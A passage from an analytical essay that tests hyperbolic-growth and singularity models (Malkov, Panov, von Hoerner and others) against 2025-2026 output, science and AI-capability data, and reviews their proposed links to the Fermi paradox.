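Johansen and Sornette also think the turn came early. Percentage population growth peaked around 1970, some 80 years before their singularity date of 2052. That gap is 4 per cent of the two thousand years they studied. They attribute the early peak to friction and the finite size of the system, which also smooth out singularities in physics. The 4 per cent is not a general rule, because on Panov's list, which covers four billion years, it would put the turn 160 million years ago.

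Much of the older evidence for a slowdown has become much less convincing. In 2018 Korotayev cited the physicist Jonathan Huebner's 2005 calculation that the number of important innovations per person peaked in the nineteenth century and would fall to the level of the Dark Ages by about 2024. That forecast now looks badly wrong. Korotayev also cited the economist Robert Gordon's 2012 paper on weak growth in the United States, which made a stronger case but was written a decade before AI became a general tool.

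### The end of a temporary transition

Malkov starts from an ordinary model of a population N with limited resources:

dN/dt = bN − dN − cN²

Here b is the birth rate, d is the death rate and c measures crowding, which kills more people as resources run short. The population is stable when b − d = cN. A technological revolution then provides new resources and lowers the crowding constant to c′. Malkov replaces b − d with cN and gets

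dN/dt ≈ (c − c′)N² = aN²

This is the square law again. Growth slows once people have used up the new resources, and the population settles at a higher level.

The substitution is correct only at the moment growth begins, because b − d equals cN only at the old population. If b − d is 2 per cent a year and the revolution raises the sustainable population from 1 to 4 units, growth starts at 1.5 per cent a year. If growth were hyperbolic, the rate would double to 3 per cent when the population reached 2 units, but in Malkov's model it falls to 1 per cent. A single drop in crowding therefore produces logistic growth, with a percentage rate that falls from the start.

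Malkov's model produces a hyperbola only if crowding keeps falling as the population grows. He does say that c′ declines gradually as innovations spread, but he needs something like Kremer's feedback between people and inventions to explain why the decline speeds up. With that addition the model is plausible, and it has a natural limit because growth can never exceed b − d. However, population growth slowed after the 1960s mainly because births fell, rather than because of crowding. Malkov allows for this in a footnote, noting that people in the new society have smaller families.

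He thinks the singularity date roughly marks the end of the first stage of a transition that began with the industrial revolution. The final stage then produces a new kind of society, and development is fairly slow until the next revolution. He compares the present with the Axial Age, when a similar burst of population growth ended around the time of Christ.

Malkov counts four such transitions: farming 10,000 years ago, cities 5,000 years ago, iron and the Axial Age 2,500 years ago, and industry 200 years ago. The gaps are 5,000, 2,500 and 2,300 years, so the last is barely shorter than the one before it. The shortcut formula gives a singularity around the year 6700. Three gaps are far too few for a forecast, but they show that Malkov's theory does not support a final singularity near 2030. He applies that date only to the current burst.

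He forecasts slower growth in the coming years as the industrial transition ends. But his model also allows a new burst of growth, with its own singularity date, if AI starts a new revolution. In 2030 it might be hard to tell whether AI was the last product of the old transition or the beginning of the next, so almost any growth rate that year would fit the theory.

### A change to a new kind of evolution

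Panov expects a change in what drives development. He thinks people can survive the crisis only if they restrain aggression, limit their use of materials, put the planet's interests above those of states and companies, and make care for nature almost instinctive. Otherwise, he expects civilisation to decline or collapse. Growth after the crisis would come from better use of the Earth's resources, because in his view expansion into space is too slow and expensive to help. He cites an expert's unfulfilled forecast from the 1970s of space stations for 25 to 100 people after 1985.

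The new driver would replace science, which Panov expects to decline through a feedback loop. Rising costs make discoveries rarer, so the public loses interest and governments cut funding, which makes discoveries rarer still. Ethical objections, such as those to human cloning, block other research. He warned that the decline could be too fast for many of the people involved to understand what was happening.

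AI can lower the cost of a discovery, which weakens the feedback. It also fits Panov's description of a new leader, because it existed for decades as a minor field. But Panov defines science as knowledge that people verify by repeatable experiments or by deduction. An AI that runs experiments and proves theorems is doing science by that definition, so its success would mean that science had kept its leading role.

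Panov expects the shift to take several decades. Around 2030, the number of major discoveries should be levelling off while each one becomes more expensive. This prediction is easier to test than his claim that the laws of evolution will change, for which he gives no measure.

### Output, science and AI in 2025 and 2026

World output is not accelerating. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast growth of 3.1 per cent for the year and 3.4 per cent for 2027, according to the Times of Oman's *IMF projects global economic growth of 3.1% in 2026* (2026). The IMF's figure for 2025 is 3.5 per cent, according to Hou's *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (2026). All three rates are below the average of about 3.7 per cent for 2000–2019. At 3.1 per cent a year, output takes 23 years to double.

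These figures rule out the literal hyperbola, under which output would be almost doubling every year. They fit a slowdown or the end of a transition, but the drop in 2026 is weak evidence for either. Hou reports that the IMF attributes much of the weakness to conflict in the Middle East, which raised energy prices, while investment in AI supported growth.

Productivity data do not settle the question yet. The IMF counts strong productivity among the reasons for growth in the United States, but says it is not yet clear whether spending on AI will make economies more productive in the long run. A delay would not be surprising, since LePoire notes that personal computers took about ten years to raise workers' productivity.

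Scientific output is harder to judge. The number of papers is rising quickly, but AI has made papers much easier to write, so the count is a less reliable measure of discoveries than it used to be. The effort needed for progress is a better test of Panov's forecast. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That supports the forecast, but the estimate describes research by people. AI systems now do a growing share of research, so discoveries per scientist may rise even if each discovery still takes more total effort than the last.

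AI capability is the clearest case of rapid growth. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of a software task by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. In March 2025 it found that the length of tasks the best models could complete in about half of attempts had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and more recently about every four months. Progress has remained very fast in 2026. Growth with a constant doubling time has no singularity date, and a single change in the doubling time is not enough evidence to estimate one.

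AI research is also the most likely place for Kurzweil's feedback to appear, because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. The feedback could make AI improve much faster while world output still grows at 3 per cent a year. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits rapid acceleration in AI, but there is no sign so far that the world economy is accelerating.

None of these measures is the macrodevelopment rate. Output can double without a new milestone, and the Axial Age is on both lists for its ideas, not its effect on production. Nobody can calculate the rate's current value until another milestone has happened and been recognised.

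Milestones on a list can grow further apart even as technological change speeds up. If AI transformed every industry by 2035, a compiler might still enter it as a single milestone, dated 2023. If the next milestone came in 2060, the gap would be 37 years, longer than the 28 years before AI, and the list would show a slowdown during the fastest technological change in history. A compiler who divided the same years into three or four AI revolutions would find that the acceleration had continued.

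## The Fermi paradox and convergence on other planets

If milestones crowd together because of a law of evolution, and not because of how people choose them, they should also crowd together on other inhabited planets. Several authors have used this idea to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations.

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" The Galaxy has more than 100 billion stars, many of them billions of years older than the Sun. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) explain in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that even a modest chance of intelligent life at each star implies many civilisations, some of which should have left visible traces. The radio astronomer von Hoerner (1975), in *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion*, cites Freeman Dyson's calculation that ships driven by hydrogen bombs could reach a thirtieth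 of the speed of light. At that speed, a ship would cross the Galaxy in about three million years, a short time by astronomical standards. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the expectation of visible traces and the fact that none have been found.

### Six billion years of chemistry

Panov extended his scaling law back to the time before life, when simple molecules formed systems that could copy themselves. Nobody can calculate from first principles how long that should take. Panov reasoned that less organised systems evolve more slowly and that chemical and biological evolution form one continuous process, so the chemical phase should be longer than the first phase of life by the usual acceleration factor.

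The first phase on his list runs from the origin of life, 4 billion years ago, to the oxygen crisis, 1.5 billion years ago. This gives

2.5 billion × 2.67 = 6.7 billion years

Extending the fitted line gives 5.5 billion years instead, because the line puts the origin of life only about 3.3 billion years ago. Panov settled on 5 to 7 billion years.

The Earth is only about 4.5 billion years old, and Panov cited a 1998 estimate that the chemical phase here took less than 0.2 billion years. He concluded that most of the chemistry had happened on planets around older stars and that its products had reached the Earth through space. If the whole chemical phase took 6 billion years, it began about 10 billion years ago, close to his date for the Galaxy's disk, whose stars contain enough heavy elements for Earth-like planets to form.

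Both ends of the first phase are uncertain. The oldest widely accepted fossils are about 3.5 billion years old, and disputed chemical traces of life date from up to 4.1 billion years ago. In 2024 Edmund Moody and colleagues used genetic data to date the last common ancestor of all living things to about 4.2 billion years ago. The table shows how long the chemical phase would be, in billions of years, for different dates.

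| Life begins (billion years ago) | Oxygen crisis 1.5 billion years ago | Oxygen crisis 2.4 billion years ago |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| 4.0 | 6.7 | 4.3 |
| 3.5 | 5.3 | 2.9 |

With Panov's date for the origin of life and geologists' current date for the first large rise of oxygen, the calculation gives 4.3 billion years for the chemistry that preceded life. That chemistry would then have begun 8.3 billion years ago, which no longer matches the age of the Galaxy's disk. The result still conflicts with the Earth's history, because even if oceans existed 4.4 billion years ago and life began as late as 3.5 billion years ago, only 0.9 billion years were available for this chemistry on Earth.

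A larger problem is that Panov multiplied a single gap by an average factor. The smallest and largest ratios on his list would give 2.8 and 18 billion years. Panov later called his result a lower limit, because the chemistry might have had several phases. But by his rule, an earlier chemical phase would have lasted about 17 billion years, longer than the universe has existed. The rule can therefore hold for at most one phase before life, and it may already fail at the origin of life. Panov mentions the geochemist Erik Galimov, who thought the chemical phase might have taken only a few million years.

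Life's early start on Earth could also be a selection effect. Intelligent life took about four billion years to evolve here, so a planet where life began late might never produce observers. Sandberg and colleagues, who credit this argument to Carter and McCrea, conclude that life's early appearance on Earth is weak evidence about how long life normally takes to begin. It might usually take far longer than 0.2 billion years, and life could have begun early on Earth by luck, without arriving from elsewhere.

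### Chemistry that spreads between stars

Panov first estimated that matter from one planet would spread through the Galaxy's disk in about 200 million years, roughly the time the disk takes to rotate once. For his 2017 article he simulated the process, with each "infected" star able to pass the chemistry to stars it came near. In the simulation, a wave moved outwards at about 30 kilometres a second and reached 70 per cent of the Galaxy in about 300 million years.

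Spreading across the Galaxy would take a twentieth of the six billion years that Panov allows for chemical evolution. The first stable self-copying system would therefore reach other planets long before they had produced their own, and would displace weaker local systems. Chemical evolution would proceed at the same pace across the Galaxy, and life would begin almost simultaneously on every suitable planet. Panov says this raises the chance of life on each planet a billionfold, because a success on any one of about a billion planets would spread to the rest.

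Life would also have the same chemistry everywhere, including the same handedness. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, and life on Earth uses almost only left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. Panov proposed shared handedness as a test. Life with the opposite handedness on a similar planet would be strong evidence against his hypothesis, but a match would be weaker support for it, because some physical process might favour one form everywhere.

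Infection is the doubtful step. At 30 kilometres a second, a rock takes about 10,000 years to travel one light year, and it must then land on a suitable planet with its chemistry intact. Panov pointed to meteorites from Mars, but these show only that neighbouring planets exchange rocks.

Simultaneous starts would remove part of the paradox, since no civilisation could have a head start of several billion years. They would not explain the silence, because 300 million years is a hundred times as long as Dyson's ships would take to cross the galaxy. For all civilisations to emerge within three million years of each other, the speed of evolution would have to match across planets to within one part in a thousand. If the first phase of life were a tenth shorter on another planet, its inhabitants would be 250 million years ahead of us.

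The hypothesis makes it harder to explain why we see no other civilisations. If life exists on every suitable planet, the rarity of life can't be the reason. Either intelligence is rare, or something happens to civilisations that keeps us from seeing them.

### Survivors with narrow beams

In his 2015 article, Panov supposes that evolution on every planet with intelligent life converges on a singularity after a very short technological period. If civilisations broadcast for a century before the singularity, and reach it at times up to 300 million years apart, the chance that a given one is in that century now is about one in three million. Any civilisation we detect has therefore almost certainly survived its singularity.

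Panov expects surviving civilisations to treat the rest of the universe with the same restraint that saved them. He calls this "exo-humanism" and sees its beginnings on Earth. Engineers sterilise spacecraft bound for Mars, and in 2003 NASA destroyed the Galileo probe in Jupiter's atmosphere to avoid contaminating the moon Europa. He thinks a civilisation with such scruples might refuse to rebuild planets or surround stars with machinery, even if it could.

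A surviving civilisation would still want contact with others. Panov expects science to lose its leading role, after which messages from other civilisations could replace it as a source of knowledge. Each civilisation would also pass on what it had received, so civilisations across the Galaxy would come to share a growing store of history, art and biology. But survivors would have only a planet's energy to use, so they would send narrow beams to individual stars. We would notice a beam only if it pointed at us while we were looking towards its source.

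The point about beams is sound and does not depend on a singularity. The ethical argument is weaker, because sterilising a probe also helps prevent false results in the search for life, and a few space missions are weak evidence of how older civilisations behave. Panov also concedes that close neighbours, for example in a star cluster, might make contact early and build "super-civilisations" that engineer on a large scale, any one of which could be detectable from Earth.

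Nazaretyan instead describes a natural selection of planetary civilisations, an idea he first published in 1991. He assumes that everything possible happens somewhere, but that under his law of techno-humanitarian balance very few civilisations, perhaps only one, can expand into the cosmos. He also considers the possibility that intelligent beings need an enemy to hold their groups together and eventually tire of sport and games as substitutes for real danger. Every civilisation would then destroy itself, which he calls the most trivial and pessimistic explanation of the cosmic silence.

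This possibility depends on human psychology, and partly on the structure of human brains, which other species may not share. His assumption that everything possible happens also weakens his argument, because if expansion is possible, someone should already have expanded, unless the single success he allows for is still to come.

### Von Hoerner's crowded planets

Von Hoerner connected the population date of 2026 with the Fermi paradox decades before Panov. He applied the square law to the 1972 growth rate of about 1.87 per cent and calculated that 54 years were left until the population became infinite. He did not expect that to happen, but he predicted "some drastic change within the next few decades".

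He thought that every civilisation would face this crisis, because medicine makes populations grow long before anyone can travel to the stars. To show that emigration would not help, he imagined colonists who travel at almost the speed of light while their population grows by 2 per cent a year. The volume they occupy must also grow by 2 per cent a year, so its radius must grow by a third of that, or 0.67 per cent. At a radius of 150 light years, this is one light year per year, and beyond that the colonists would have to travel faster than light.

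Von Hoerner counted 30,000 habitable planets inside this sphere, enough to delay the crisis by 500 years. He seems to have mistaken the sphere's volume, about 500,000 cubic parsecs, for its number of stars. His own figure for the density of stars gives about 31,000 stars and 1,900 habitable planets. Those planets would fill up in less than 400 years, which makes his argument slightly stronger.

However, the calculation shows only that emigration cannot sustain rapid growth, not that nobody will emigrate. A population growing by 0.001% a year would fill a billion planets in about two million years, if its ships could reach them fast enough.

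Von Hoerner suggested three explanations for the silence, which could also combine: life or intelligence is rare, advanced civilisations lose interest in technology, or they become too stable to attempt anything large. He feared the last most. A civilisation that had survived overpopulation, nuclear weapons and genetic decline might be so tightly regulated that it stagnated for good, which he called "the crisis to end all crises". He hoped, as Panov later did, that radio contact with other civilisations could prevent this.

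Population growth on Earth slowed without the strict world government he thought necessary. His energy forecast also failed. He assumed growth of 7 per cent a year, which would have raised consumption from 6.6 terawatts to about 290 by 2026, but the actual figure is about 20. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search* (2018) uses newer data to redo his calculations, which had put several such "doomsdays" between 2020 and 2050. Humanity, the only civilisation on which his theory can be checked, has so far avoided both the explosion and the stagnation.

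### Burnout, or a turn away from growth

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, start from research on cities. In 2007 Luís Bettencourt and colleagues found that a city's economic output, patents and crime grow faster than its population, roughly as the population to the power 1.2. Doubling the population therefore multiplies them by about 2.3. If resources grow in this way, the population N follows

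dN/dt = aN^β − bN

where a and b are constants and β is the exponent. When β is greater than 1 and the city is large enough to grow at all, N reaches infinity in a finite time. Before then, the city must collapse or find an innovation that resets the equation. The time between resets is proportional to 1/N^(β − 1), so larger cities must innovate more often. With β at 1.2 the effect is mild, since the population must grow 32-fold before the interval halves.

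Wong and Bartlett suggest that the internet is turning the world into one global city. Eventually the next crisis would arrive before people could find the next innovation, and civilisation would collapse or regress, an outcome they call "asymptotic burnout". The alternative is a "homeostatic awakening", in which a civilisation understands the danger in time and gives up growth for stability. Wong and Bartlett cite the recovery of the ozone layer, cuts in nuclear arsenals and the moratorium on whaling as small examples of this. Expansion would end in both cases, so few civilisations would spread across the Galaxy.

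They also argue that if β is below 2, a civilisation could in principle keep innovating forever, whereas above 2 the intervals add up to a finite time. This is correct if the population rises by a fixed number from one reset to the next. If it rises by a fixed factor, the intervals form a geometric sequence like Panov's, and there is a final date for any β above 1. The city data do not show which of these applies, or therefore whether a global city would have a final date.

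Wong and Bartlett say their hypothesis could provide a theoretical basis for *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009). Haqq-Misra and Baum argued there that exponential growth may be unsustainable, so the absence of fast-expanding civilisations does not rule out slow-growing ones. Wong and Bartlett admit they have no evidence yet for their hypothesis. They add that civilisations close to burnout might be the easiest to detect, because they would be disturbing their planets the most.

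Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, object that a pattern found in cities need not hold for a whole civilisation. The pattern varies even among cities. In India, for example, crime grows more slowly than population, with an exponent of 0.87. They also regard the fall of places such as Angkor and Babylon as local reorganisations, after which neighbours and successors used much of what remained. Governments can learn from such failures and may get better at preventing them.

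World population growth is another difficulty for the global-city model. Under the model, closer connections should have raised the growth rate, but it has fallen since the internet spread.

Jackson and Criado-Perez need to show only a non-negligible chance that a civilisation keeps growing, not that most do. Wong and Bartlett partly allow for this. As *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) points out, they leave open a small possibility of expansionist civilisations that get past an extremely selective barrier, the "Great Filter".

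### Disappearing into inner space

The futurist John Smart proposed in *The transcension hypothesis* (2012) that advanced civilisations turn inwards instead of expanding. He thinks they move into ever smaller and denser systems as they become more complex, with a growing capacity for simulation. In *The goodness of the universe* (Centauri Dreams, 2021), he describes the physical limit as something like a black hole, where civilisations might meet and compare what they have learned.

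Smart argues mainly by analogy with biology. An embryo develops along a predictable path, and he thinks the universe produces some of its structures in the same way. Mind Matters' *The Aliens Exist—But Evolved Into Virtual Reality at a Nanoscale* (2020) quotes him calling civilisations that stay in normal space "developmental failures", which should be very rare. He still expects young civilisations to make brief broadcasts and do a little galactic engineering.

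Computers have become smaller and denser, but they are still far from being black holes, and there is no known way to communicate from inside one. A civilisation could turn inwards and still send out probes. If there were a billion civilisations and one in a million did not turn inwards, a thousand would remain in normal space.

### Silence without a singularity

All these explanations require almost every civilisation to behave alike. Sandberg and colleagues note that the paradox would largely remain even if 99 per cent of civilisations destroyed themselves. The evidence for such uniform behaviour comes from a single planet. Von Hoerner pointed out that one case can suggest an average but gives no indication of the error. The case is also biased, because only a planet with intelligent life has anyone to ask the question.

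The lack of any sign of alien civilisations may not need a special explanation. Sandberg and colleagues illustrate this with nine conditions that must all hold before a civilisation can arise at a star. If each has a probability of 0.1, the combined chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is about 4 in 10^44. If the nine probabilities are instead unknown, and each could be anything from 0 to 0.2, each still averages 0.1. But the chance of an empty galaxy rises to 21 per cent, because a few very low values can make the product tiny.

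They then drew published estimates of the real factors at random and combined them. The average result was 53 million detectable civilisations in the Galaxy, but in 30 per cent of cases the expected number was below one. Their own review of the science suggested even greater uncertainty, because the chance of life arising on a suitable planet was uncertain by at least 200 powers of ten. Panov's billionfold increase would offset only nine of those powers of ten.

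The lack of any detected signs of other civilisations is only weak evidence that civilisations reach a singularity, because it could also be explained by life or intelligence being rare. It does not support a date near 2030, because the Galaxy would look just as quiet if civilisations usually reached that crisis five thousand years later in their history.
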